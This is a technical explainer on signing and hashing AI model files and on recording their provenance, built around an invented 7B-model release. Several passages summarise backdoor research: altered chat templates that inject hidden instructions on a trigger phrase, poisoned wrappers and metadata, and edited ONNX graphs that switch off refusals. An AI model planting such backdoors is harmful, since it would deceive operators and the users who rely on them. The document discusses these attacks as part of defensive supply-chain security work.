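# Signed model profiles and hash-bound provenance for AI models: how to make them, distribute them, check them, and where they fail

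## What a signed model profile is and what it can show

A signed model profile is a digitally signed record that links an AI model's name and version to the exact files that make up the model and to an account of how those files were produced. Someone who has downloaded a model can use the profile to check that the files are the ones a particular laboratory or company released, and to see which claims about the model that organization has signed. Software publishers have signed their programs in much the same way for decades. "Profile" is an umbrella term, because the schemes now in use produce its parts separately and under various names.

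### The files in a release

A language model offered for download is a directory of files. The weights, the numbers adjusted during training, take up nearly all of the space. A configuration file holds the settings a program uses to build the network before it loads the weights. The *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used Hugging Face software library, lists the number of layers and the hidden size (the width of each layer) among these settings. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the numbered pieces that the model processes. The chat template is a short program that formats a conversation as a single text, with markers to show who is speaking. Some releases also include their own code. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software, distinguishes inert data files from files that a computer executes, and classifies some data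 formats as dangerous even to load.

Alder-7B is an invented example of a typical model release. Its 7 billion parameters (also called weights) take up about 14 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The laboratory that trained it publishes five files.

| File of Alder-7B (invented) | Approximate size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 7 GB | first half of the weights |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | 7 GB | second half of the weights |
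| config.json | 1 KB | settings of the network |
| tokenizer.json | 9 MB | vocabulary and rules for cutting up text |
| chat_template.jinja | 4 KB | layout of a conversation |

The last three files make up less than a thousandth of the bytes, but the model's behaviour depends on them. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models, both derived from Mistral-7B, that mark the speakers differently. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Deliberate changes can do more damage than a mix-up. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the templates of eighteen models from seven families, so that a chosen phrase in the user's message triggered hidden instructions. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent. The weights stayed the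 same, so checking a profile that covered only the weights would not have revealed the change.

### From producer to operator

The producer makes and signs a model, the distributor stores it and passes it on, and the operator runs it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, calls operators "consumers" and notes that a consumer who alters a model and publishes the result also becomes a producer. The producer and operator seldom belong to the same organisation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) gives as a particular reason for signing that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it.

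A model hub, a public site where producers upload their files, usually sits between the producer and the operator. The hub run by the company Hugging Face held more than 2 million models by April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). An operator asks for a model by name and can also specify a version with a tag, a branch or a commit hash (the identifier of one saved state of the directory), as Hugging Face explains.

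In the invented example, the laboratory uploads Alder-7B to a hub. A third party downloads it, quantizes it (stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits on cheaper hardware) and uploads the smaller copy from its own account. A hospital downloads that copy and runs it on its own servers. This route is realistic. Fogel and colleagues observe that large producers typically release full-precision weights and that community members make the quantized files users deploy. In April 2026 they counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the main format for quantized models, across about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face.

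Someone could change the bytes at any stage of this journey. An insider at the laboratory could alter the weights after training and before release. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says in an episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that interns have sabotaged other interns' training by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the weights. On the hub, an intruder or a dishonest employee could replace files, and a stranger could upload an altered copy under a name that resembles the laboratory's. The third party has to rewrite the weight files to quantize the model, and could insert a new template at the same time. Months later, someone with access to the hospital's storage could alter the copy there. A signature covers only the time between signing and checking, so CoSAI wants producers to sign as early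 as possible and operators to check just before loading the model into memory.

Inspecting a model's files is a poor substitute for a signed profile. Google's 2023 proposal, from which much of this work grew, compares inspection with reverse engineering a compiled program to look for malware, and concludes that it cannot settle whether someone has injected bad behaviour. Maruseac told the OpenSSF podcast that you find out only when you run the model. Even running it may not reveal the problem, since the altered templates of Fogel and colleagues did nothing unusual until the trigger phrase appeared. The description on the hub is no more reliable, because whoever uploads a model also writes its documentation. Help Net Security gives the example of a page that presents a modified copy of another model as one trained from scratch.

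### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Anyone who runs it on the first weight file of the invented Alder-7B gets the same string on any machine, as long as the file is the same. Changing a single bit of a single weight produces an unrelated string. Other files with the same digest must exist, since there are more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one. A mismatch between digests doesn't show how much the files differ, so a harmless difference in rounding looks the same as a wholesale replacement of the model.

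A digest alone is useful only if the hospital can trust its source. If the hospital copies the digest from the hub page that also offers the file, an intruder who replaced the file can replace the digest too.

Digital signatures close that gap. The laboratory generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which it gives to everyone. A signing program computes a signature from the private key and the data. A checking program then uses the public key to test whether the signature is valid for that data. Nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature without the private key, and a signature made for one piece of data fails the check on any other. An intruder at the hub can delete the laboratory's signature on Alder-7B, but cannot make a new one for altered files.

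The hospital still has to know that the public key is the laboratory's. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the hospital already trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or automated process. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the signing-service project Sigstore, describes certificates that refer to the login identity of a developer or training workflow and stay valid just long enough to sign one model. For Alder-7B, the certificate might name the laboratory's release workflow.

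A laboratory usually signs a single manifest, which lists the model's files, instead of signing each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes each entry in the manifest as a file's path paired with its hash. Separate signatures would be a nuisance to collect, and they would not detect a mixture of genuine files from different versions, such as the weights of one release with the template of an older one. The manifest of Alder-7B has five entries, and other documents can refer to the model by its root digest, which is computed over the whole manifest. To check the original release, an operator verifies the signature on the manifest, computes the digests of the files they hold, and compares them with the entries. If someone has edited the chat template, four entries match and the fifth does not. CoSAI considers the model's signature invalid if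 even one entry does not match.

An attestation is a signed statement that identifies its subject by digest and claims something about it. For example, the laboratory might sign a statement that the model with Alder-7B's root digest correctly answered 71% of the questions on a medical test (both the model and the score are invented). Because the statement refers to the digest, nobody can pass it off as being about a different model with the same name. A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of which code and data were loaded.

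### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI sorts the statements in a profile into three kinds, each ending in the words "as attested by identity A". An integrity claim gives the digest of model X. A provenance claim gives the process P and inputs I that produced model X. A property claim states another property of model X, such as a benchmark score. In the invented example, the laboratory could attest that version 1.0 of Alder-7B has a particular root digest, that a specific training program produced the model from specific datasets, and that the model scored 71% on the medical test.

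The signature protects all of these claims equally well against later editing, but an operator can check some much more fully than others. Anyone who holds the files can confirm the integrity claim by hashing them. Hardly anyone can repeat the training, so the provenance claim depends on the laboratory's honesty and on the security of the system that wrote the record. A test score lies in between, since an operator can rerun the test if the questions are public and the laboratory has described the conditions. A valid signature shows that the signer made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have been lying or mistaken. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it writes that consumers can believe the information in the attestation once the signature proves valid, though its next sentence allows for this possibility.

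Provenance claims are still useful, especially after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned or a training framework turns out to have a flaw, records that name the inputs let an investigator find the affected models without asking every producer. Property claims add information that a digest cannot express. CoSAI's paper acknowledges that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and a backdoor that entered the weights before signing will pass the integrity check. The paper therefore proposes letting producers attach test results and other documentation in signed form. Identity A does not have to be the producer. A hub can sign a claim about a model it has received, and an outside tester can sign the score it measured.

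### Deciding whom to believe

Anyone can generate a key pair, so an intruder who has altered Alder-7B can compute new digests, write a new manifest and sign it with his own key, and every calculation in the check will still be correct. Only the name attached to the key reveals the forgery. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand whose signature it will accept for this model, and CoSAI puts the identity first, before the signature and the files. OpenSSF's tool follows the same logic. In Sigstore's examples, a user verifying a model has to enter the identity that should have signed it and the login provider that vouches for that identity.

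Unlike someone who runs the original files, the hypothetical hospital can't use the laboratory's signature to verify its quantized copy, because the copy's weight files have different digests. If the third party has signed the copy, the hospital can verify that signature, but it is then relying on a party it may know nothing about.

CoSAI recommends what it calls the claimant model, in which producers make signed claims, consumers choose whom to trust, and a producer whose claim proves false loses some of that trust. An operator can remove a compromised signer from its list of trusted signers without waiting for a central body to act. But the penalty comes after the harm, and only if somebody discovers the falsehood, which may never happen for a claim about training data.

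Many operators will also have little basis for judging a signer. In the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac describes a shortcut for them, in which the hub verifies the signature and displays a badge. Users who trust the hub rely on the badge, and the others run the check themselves. Relying on the badge is convenient, but it means trusting the distributor, which signing was supposed to make unnecessary. CoSAI says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model. That is true for operators who check the files against an identity they learned from somewhere other than the hub, but not for those who rely on the badge.

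### History and names

In October 2023 Google proposed extending Sigstore signatures and SLSA provenance records from conventional software to AI models. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 (NVIDIA, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool on 4 April 2025. On 25 June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standard independent of any one program. Version 1.1 of the tool followed around October 2025.

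These schemes use other names for the parts of a "signed model profile". OMS produces a signature bundle, which contains the manifest. The record of how a model was made is called "provenance" in SLSA and a provenance claim or attestation in CoSAI's paper. An inventory of the components and datasets behind a model is called an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. A model card is a description that producers write for human readers, and they can sign it too. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest. Unlike the OMS manifest, it protects the producer's property from the operator by setting the conditions under which a customer's hardware may decrypt the weights, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

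These parts are also stored in separate files for now. An OMS file can hold only one kind of statement, and Maruseac told the OpenSSF podcast in July 2026 that a model that has been altered many times could end up with a few weight files and tens of signature and attestation files. His group wants to combine them all into one file in version 2, but had not agreed on its format at the time.

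## Choosing the files and computing the hashes

The producer first decides which files make up the model. The signature does not protect any file the producer leaves out, however strong the hash function is. A program then hashes the chosen files, writes the hashes in a fixed format, and computes one root digest over them.

### Making the manifest

The safest list contains every file in the release directory except a few left out deliberately. The signature file can't be on it because it doesn't exist until the list is finished. A producer may also leave out the readme so that correcting a typo doesn't require signing the model again. An example in the documentation for OpenSSF's signing library, Sigstore's *model_signing*, skips README.md and the version-control files git keeps in the directory. Anyone can change a skipped file without invalidating the signature. That is safe for a file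 the inference software never reads, although a forged readme could still persuade someone to run the model with dangerous settings.

The path in each entry should be relative to the top of the release directory, because the laboratory and the hospital will keep the model in different places. The signing program also needs a rule for symbolic links, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere. It can hash the file a link points to, or refuse any directory that contains a link. Ignoring links would leave the files they point to unprotected.

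The program then writes the list in canonical form, a single agreed format. Two computers may list the same directory in different orders, and one program may write digests in uppercase while another uses lowercase. Either difference would change the digest of the list, so the canonical form fixes the order of the entries, the spelling of paths and digests, and the spacing. CoSAI places this step between hashing and signing, and suggests computing the root digest as part of it.

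The OMS manifest is an in-toto statement, a general format for signed claims about software. CoSAI also considered SPDX (a standard for software bills of materials), C2PA (a standard for the provenance of media files) and the OCI format for container images, but prefers the in-toto statement because the others do more than a model signature needs.

The manifest of the invented Alder-7B, sorted by path, might look like this. The digests are placeholders, shortened to their first four and last four characters.

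| Path | Size | SHA-256 digest (placeholder) |
|---|---|---|
| chat_template.jinja | 4 KB | 9c41…e07b |
| config.json | 1 KB | 03da…77f2 |
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors | 7 GB | b86e…1c59 |
| model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | 7 GB | 4f10…a3d8 |
| tokenizer.json | 9 MB | e725…60bc |

The root digest is the SHA-256 digest of these five lines in canonical form, say 5be0…93c4. The calculation should include the paths, because a root computed from the digests alone would stay the same if someone renamed a file without changing its place in the order.

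Suppose the laboratory corrects a mistake in the chat template and releases the model again. Only the first entry changes, say to 2f86…11da, but the root digest becomes d17a…608f. Any attestation that refers to the old root, such as the one for the 71% score on the medical test, doesn't apply to the new release. This is inconvenient for the laboratory but correct, since the new template could change the score.

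### How finely to divide the model

The laboratory can compute one digest for the whole release, one for each file, one for each portion of a file, or one for each tensor. A tensor is an array of weights, such as the matrix in one layer. The table assumes that Alder-7B has 300 tensors and that the laboratory cuts its weight files into 1 GB portions. These portions are also called shards, but many people use that word for the weight files themselves.

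| Method | Digests for Alder-7B (invented) | What a verifier can check separately | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash over everything | 1 | nothing | only one processor core can work on it |
| One per file | 5 | any file | a large file still occupies one core |
| One per shard | 17 | any 1 GB portion, or a small file | both sides must cut the files at the same points |
| Merkle tree over tensors | 300, combined into one root | any tensor | the program must understand the weight format, and the small files need their own entries |

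A single hash is slow because each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one. The program must also mark where each file begins and ends, because otherwise someone can move bytes from the end of one file to the start of the next without changing the hash. CoSAI considers a single hash suitable only for small models.

With one digest per file, several cores can hash files at once, and an operator can check only the files it will use. CoSAI gives the example of a hub that offers the same model both as safetensors and as pickles, a Python format that can run code when loaded. An operator that needs only the safetensors can skip the pickles. Such selective checking is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's rule that the signature is valid only if every component matches. An operator can satisfy the purpose of both by listing the files it needs, checking all of them, and loading the model from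 a directory that contains nothing else.

Hashing a large file in shards lets several cores share the work. If one gigabyte is corrupted, an operator can also download only that gigabyte again. Each entry must then give the start and end of the shard as well as the file's path. Version 1.1.1 of OpenSSF's library supports both files and shards, and can detect from the signature which one the signer used. Its documentation mentions tensors as a possible unit, but this version does not yet support them.

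A Merkle tree starts with the digests of the individual pieces. The program joins neighbouring digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one digest, the root, remains. With 300 tensors, this takes nine rounds. To show that one tensor belongs to Alder-7B, the laboratory needs to supply only that tensor and nine other digests, which total 288 bytes. If the laboratory retrains a single tensor, its program has to rehash only that tensor and the nine nodes above it.

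Hashing each layer or tensor separately is useful when a producer changes only part of a model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) proposes a digest for each layer so that an auditor can confirm that fine-tuning changed only some layers. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) suggests verifying shared layers once and reusing the result for every variant that contains them. Tensor digests also stay the same when a model is converted from pickle to safetensors, although the file digest changes, provided that the hashing program reads the tensors in the same order and number format.

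A tensor digest has to cover more than the numbers, because the same bytes can describe a matrix with 4,096 rows or one with 8,192, and moving an array to a different layer changes the network. The entry should therefore record the tensor's name, shape and number format. For most releases, one digest per file is simpler, and it covers these details because the file contains them.

### Four changes and the checks that miss them

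A correct manifest is of little use if the verifier compares it badly with the files. In the table's invented example, someone changes the hospital's copy of the original Alder-7B release in four ways. A full comparison detects all four changes, but a plausible shortcut misses each of them.

| Change | Result of a full comparison | Shortcut that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit chat_template.jinja | one digest differs | hashing only the weight files |
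| Swap the names of the two weight files | two digests differ | checking only that each digest occurs somewhere in the manifest |
| Delete chat_template.jinja | one entry has no file | looking up each file on disk in the manifest |
| Add a file called model_code.py | one file has no entry | looking for each manifest entry on disk |

Swapping the names of Alder-7B's weight files might do no damage, or it might stop the model from loading, depending on how the inference program finds its tensors. Swapping names is a bigger problem in a release with two templates, one for ordinary conversation and one for using outside tools. The swap would put the wrong instructions in front of every request, although every digest in the manifest would still match a file on disk.

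Missing files can be as harmful as altered ones. If the template is missing, a program may fall back on a default layout that the model was not trained on.

An added file that the manifest doesn't list is probably the easiest change to overlook, because every file the laboratory signed is still present and correct. Some inference programs search for particular file names or prefer one weight format over another, so they might load the new file in place of a signed one. CoSAI names components missing from the manifest as a reason for a hub to reject a model. In the method Sigstore describes, the library hashes the current directory, builds a second manifest, and compares the two complete lists, which detects both deleted and added files. The comparison doesn't cover files the signer chose to skip, so an operator should know which they are.

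### When the signature covers only part of the model

The altered templates of Fogel and colleagues showed why configuration files need the same protection as the weights. Similarly, if someone swaps the numbers for "increase" and "reduce" in Alder-7B's tokenizer.json, the hospital's screen shows "increase" when the model produces the token for "reduce". A wrong number of layers in config.json would normally stop the model from loading, but other settings, such as the token that ends an answer, can change without any error message.

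Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, examined what happens when a signature leaves out the files around the model. They tested fifteen language and vision-language models, some open and some available only through a company's interface. They changed only the wrapper, which is the code that builds the prompt and processes the answer, and the metadata, which holds the settings the wrapper reads, leaving the weights, training data and inference system untouched. The altered applications inserted harmless, visible text such as a banner into the answers.

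Without any defence, the inserted text appeared in 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. Arif and colleagues then considered partial signing with Sigstore, where the signature covers the weights, containers or packages but not the wrapper and metadata. The text still appeared in 73% to 82% of answers. The signature probably didn't cause even this modest drop, because a check that never reads the altered files can't stop them from working. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to the way programs display, parse and filter the answers. Partial signing should therefore count as no protection for the files it omits.

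They conclude that signing the complete bundle and verifying it at inference time blocks the attack by construction. This argument is logical rather than measured, but it is sound against someone who alters the files after the producer has signed them. It doesn't help if the signer wrote the malicious wrapper. They also state that signing everything is rare on open model hubs, because people treat templates and configuration files as interface code to edit freely. They offer no count, though the habit they describe explains why a producer might hesitate to sign such files.

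For applications whose wrapper has to change after release, Arif and colleagues propose a filter that compares the wrapper with a trusted digest while the application is running. The filter normalizes spaces and removes comments before hashing, so that cosmetic edits don't trigger a refusal. This is risky because indentation in Python decides which instructions belong to a condition, and the spaces in a chat template become part of the prompt. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that too much normalization may let through an edit that changes the meaning. Hashing the exact bytes avoids the problem, but the producer then has to sign again after every edit. Only the manifest, which the signing program writes, should be put in canonical form, and the files should be hashed unchanged.

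Some model formats also contain the computation graph, which lists the operations that turn an input into an output and the connections between them. One is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which developers use to move models between programs. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) altered the graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, without retraining them or changing their learned weights. A secret phrase in the prompt then switched off the models' refusals. On harmful requests from a public test set called AdvBench, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Answers took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds, so an operator would be unlikely to notice the change from the speed.

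Both models would have passed a check on the weights alone. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing or signing the full graph definition, so that any change to the operations or their order invalidates the signature. They would also like a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, and automatic comparisons each time a company redeploys a model.

A digest of the complete ONNX file covers the graph stored in it, so an ordinary manifest with one entry per file would reveal a change to the graph. The claim that traditional model checksums are ineffective against such changes is therefore too strong. It holds only for checksums computed over the weight tensors alone, so a producer who chooses a Merkle tree over tensors must add a separate entry for the graph.

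Alder-7B doesn't have this problem, because safetensors files contain no graph. The inference software builds the network from its own code and the settings in config.json. But that code determines how the weights are used, and it may be outside the release, where the laboratory's manifest can't cover it.

### Settings outside the release

The laboratory never sees many of the hospital's choices that affect the answers. Arif and colleagues point out that wrapper code can change how an answer presents a refusal, a recommendation or a citation, and that users tend to attribute all of this to the model itself. Spoczynski and Melara add that a compromised library or driver can affect a model's integrity, while current checks cover only the model's files.

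| Setting | What it affects | What a record could contain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | standing instructions placed before every conversation | digest of the exact text |
| Sampling settings | how the program picks each token, for example the temperature (how much randomness it allows) | the values, or the permitted range |
| Inference engine | the code that runs the network, including its defaults and rounding | name, version and digest of the package |
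| Wrapper and routing rules | how the application builds prompts, edits answers and chooses between models | digest of each file |
| Drivers and hardware | small numerical differences, and faults in the driver | version and type |

A configuration hash could cover all of these settings. The operator writes them and the model's root digest into one small file, puts the file into canonical form and hashes it. The canonical form has to fix how numbers are written, as well as order and spacing, because 0.2 and 0.20 are the same temperature but different text. If the system prompt contains today's date, the operator can replace the date with a placeholder before hashing, so that the hash doesn't change every day. If users may choose the temperature, the file should give the limits.

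The hospital has to sign this record itself, because the laboratory doesn't know the hospital's settings. The laboratory could make a similar record for its own tests. The attestation for the invented 71% score would then include the configuration hash as well as the root digest. If the hospital's hash differs, the hospital knows that the score came from a model running with a different configuration. It can't tell from the hash whether the difference is a new driver or a different system prompt, so the laboratory should publish the settings file too. A company that wants to keep its system prompt confidential can publish only the digest, provided that the prompt isn't short or predictable enough to guess.

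The configuration hash identifies a settings file but doesn't prove that the program ran with those settings, so the operator also needs evidence from the machine that ran it.

### How long hashing takes

The time to hash a model on one core is the model's size divided by the hashing rate, as long as the disk can deliver the data fast enough. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, which occupied 8,623 MB, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function, so the slowest rate was 0.33 GB per second. SHA-256 is usually faster than this because modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for it. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256 would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second.

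| Hashing rate | Alder-7B, 14 GB (invented) | Model of 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s | 42 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 1.4 GB/s | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2.8 GB/s | 5 seconds | 50 seconds |

A 140 GB model has about 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. One core hashing 0.33 GB per second would need 7 minutes to hash it. If the model were split into shards, eight cores could hash them in parallel in 53 seconds, as long as the disk could keep up. An operator can also hash a model while it downloads, which removes most of the wait for the first check.

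A 10-second delay hardly matters to a hospital that starts its model once a week. The delay matters more to a company that starts new copies of a large model whenever demand rises, or to a laboratory that wants to check every saved state during training. Gan and Ghodsi argue that the threat from insiders calls for checking before every use, and that slow hashing makes people choose between security and efficiency.

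Hashing time is easy to exaggerate, however. Spoczynski and Melara write that verifying a 100 GB model with SHA-256 on a CPU can take several minutes, but their own estimate for the 10,000 models implies 36 to 72 seconds for a model that size.

### Hashing in GPU memory

Large models usually run on GPUs, processors that carry out thousands of calculations at once. A GPU does little to speed up ordinary SHA-256 hashing of a file, because each step needs the result of the previous one. A Merkle tree avoids most of this waiting by letting the GPU hash all the pieces of the file at the same time. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry works this way. One program divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block in a separate thread. A second program then combines the digests in pairs until one is left. Alder-7B would have about 1.7 million blocks, whose digests the second program could combine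 in 21 rounds.

The main complication is that PyTorch, the software library that loads the model, scatters the layers across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to handle this.

| Version of Sentry | How it works | Extra memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | copies all the layers into one continuous stretch, then hashes it | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | hashes each layer separately, then combines the results | 54 MB |
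| In-place | hashes all the layers where they are, using a table of their addresses | 54 MB |

The in-place version was fastest in most tests. The per-layer version produces a digest for every layer but was usually the slowest, especially for models with many small layers. ResNet152, an image model with 932 layers, took longer to hash this way than VGG19, which has 2.4 times as many weights but only 38 layers.

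The coalesced and in-place versions usually give different root digests for the same weights, because a block can run from the end of one layer into the next in the coalesced version but stops at the boundary in the in-place version. The signed record therefore has to specify the method so that a verifier can check the signature. Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four NVIDIA GPU models (RTX A6000, V100, A30 and A100) produced identical digests.

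Most of the speed measurements compare an RTX A6000 with a 64-core AMD workstation processor. The in-place Merkle version ranged from 11 times faster than the CPU (GPT2 with SHA-256) to 269 times faster (GPT2-XL with SHA3, another standard hash function). With SHA-256, the gain on the A6000 never exceeded 30-fold, because the CPU has special instructions that speed up that hash. The A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times the CPU's speed on GPT2-XL.

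The CPU time of 26 seconds is probably for SHA3, since SHA3 showed the largest gain. If so, the A6000 needed about a tenth of a second, a rate of roughly 90 GB per second. At this rate, Alder-7B would take 0.16 seconds and a 140 GB model 1.6 seconds, although the larger model wouldn't fit in the card's 48 GB of memory. These are extrapolations, since the largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, less than a quarter of Alder-7B's.

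The rest of the procedure adds little overhead. Signing a record with a single digest took 9 milliseconds on the GPU, and signing one with all the layer digests of ResNet152 took 38 milliseconds. The records were 558 bytes and 294 KB, respectively.

Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which adds the digests of the blocks together instead of hashing them in pairs. Each block's position goes into its digest because the sum would otherwise be the same in any order. A program can update the result after one block changes by subtracting the old digest and adding the new one. Gan and Ghodsi report that this was 5 to 500 times faster than a CPU version of the same method. They also use lattice hashing for training data, which programs shuffle before use. But a sum is easier to attack than a chained hash of the same length, so Sentry's 64-byte lattice digest may not be as strong as a 32-byte SHA-256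 digest.

Hashing on the GPU has other advantages besides speed. NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology can move weights from storage straight into GPU memory, while hashing them on the CPU would require sending them through the CPU first. Also, if the CPU checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, someone with access to the memory or the connection could alter them after the check. Spoczynski and Melara make this risk central to their argument, and propose to address it by hashing the weights in the same memory where the model will run.

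That argument is convincing for the weights, but the evidence is incomplete. Gan and Ghodsi ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still passes data through CPU memory, so they haven't measured the benefit of a direct path. Their method also hashes only the tensors, so the operator still has to check the template, tokenizer and configuration file in the ordinary way. These are small enough to hash in a fraction of a second.

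Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, designed a system for Intel GPUs that computes SHA-256 and SHA-384 digests and arranges them in a Merkle tree. If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the system processes it in chunks and keeps only the digest of each chunk. The researchers plan to add hardware attestation by combining the system with Intel's trusted execution environment, so that the hardware could sign a statement about the check. This depends on an extension that would bring the GPU inside the protected area.

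They claim that the system cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere that it needs less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but they publish no measured times for either claim. The second would require more than 1,000 GB per second, over ten times the rate estimated above for Sentry. It could apply only to weights already in GPU memory, because they say the connection to the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so transferring 100 GB would take about 3 seconds.

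Their sample code also leaves open the gap they set out to close. The loading function reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it, so someone could replace the file between the two steps. As printed, the code also marks the model as verified without comparing the digest to an expected value, unless the caller supplies the signers' keys. An operator who adapted this code would need to hash and load the same copy of the weights, and to refuse any model without a signed digest.

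## Recording where the model came from

An operator who has checked all five digests of the invented Alder-7B knows that the files are the laboratory's, but not what data and programs produced them. The laboratory can supply that history in a provenance record, an attestation of how it made the model. The record needs a fixed format so that the hospital's software can read it and match it to the right files.

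### The in-toto statement

The usual format is the in-toto statement, which OMS also uses for its manifest. The *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. The subject lists the artifacts the claim is about, each with its digest. The predicate holds the claim, and software uses the predicate type to interpret it. The fourth field gives the version of the statement format.

A statement about the training of Alder-7B might look like the one below. The names and digests are invented. A real statement uses web addresses for the types and the builder's identifier, which are shortened here to plain names.

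```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "Alder-7B 1.0",
      "digest": { "sha256": "5be0…93c4" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "language model training v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "alder-training",
        "ref": "release-1.0",
        "config": "train-7b.yaml"
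      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "alder-training",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "7c2e…40ab" } },
        { "name": "web-text",
          "digest": { "sha256": "a91d…5f03" } },
        { "name": "medical-articles",
          "digest": { "sha256": "61fc…e8b2" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "laboratory training cluster" }
    }
  }
}
```

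The attestation for the 71% score on the medical test would have the same subject but a different predicate type and predicate.

The name in the subject is optional because software matches subjects only by digest. If a hub renames Alder-7B, the attestation still applies.

A subject may have digests from several hash functions, and in-toto counts two sets of digests as matching if any one digest matches. If the laboratory listed an obsolete MD5 digest next to the SHA-256 digest, an insider who had prepared two files with the same MD5 digest could swap one for the other and still get a match. The specification therefore tells producers and consumers to agree on acceptable algorithms.

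The other mistake is to list Alder-7B's five files as five subjects. A program that needs only one subject to match would then accept the genuine weights with a forged chat template. A single subject with the root digest avoids this, but the hospital's software must be able to compute the root from the manifest, because no file in the release has that digest.

### What a SLSA record adds

The in-toto format does not specify what the predicate contains. SLSA defines a provenance predicate meant to let consumers verify that a build met their expectations and let others repeat the build. For a model, the "build" is the training run or a later step such as fine-tuning.

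| Field | Entry for Alder-7B (invented) | What an operator does with it |
|---|---|---|
| builder | the laboratory's training cluster | accepts only known builders, each with its own signer |
| build type | language model training | uses it to interpret the parameters |
| external parameters | repository, branch and configuration file | compares them with expected values and rejects unexpected fields |
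| internal parameters | number of GPUs | nothing, unless something goes wrong |
| resolved dependencies | digests of the code and datasets | looks for inputs known to be bad |
| by-products | digest of the training log | keeps it for an investigation |

The builder means everyone and everything that must be trustworthy for the record to be true, including the hardware and the staff who run the service. The person who starts a training run chooses the external parameters but shouldn't be able to write the record. This separation makes a SLSA record stronger evidence than a description a researcher types in afterwards.

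SLSA calls the external parameters untrusted for the same reason. Suppose an employee trains Alder-7B from a private branch that adds fine-tuning data. A trustworthy platform will record the branch and sign the record, and only an operator who reads the parameters will notice. Some checks don't read them. The blog Engineer in Tokyo points out that GitHub's official command-line tool verifies the signature and compares the expected owner or repository with the signing certificate, without needing the contents of the SLSA predicate.

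Operators must also accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. For example, GitHub may sign records for its own build service, GitHub Actions, but not for Google Cloud Build. Training settings can include hundreds of values, which would be tedious to check one by one. SLSA recommends keeping such settings in a file alongside the source code, so that operators can check them all by verifying the file.

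The list of inputs may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, even at Build Level 3, its strictest level. Google (2023), in proposing SLSA for models, described the provenance as including all build inputs. But a training program that downloads text as it runs could read thousands of documents missing from the record. A laboratory can reduce this risk by cutting the training job off from the network and giving it only the datasets on the list.

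*SLSA for Models*, a small proof-of-concept project from Sigstore, shows how to generate these records on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud Platform. A laboratory that trains on its own cluster is its own builder, so the hospital has to trust it both to train the model and to record how it was trained.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what a model contains. For a dataset used to train Alder-7B, it would give the name and licence. A provenance record describes how someone made the model, so it would show which training run used the dataset, and with which code.

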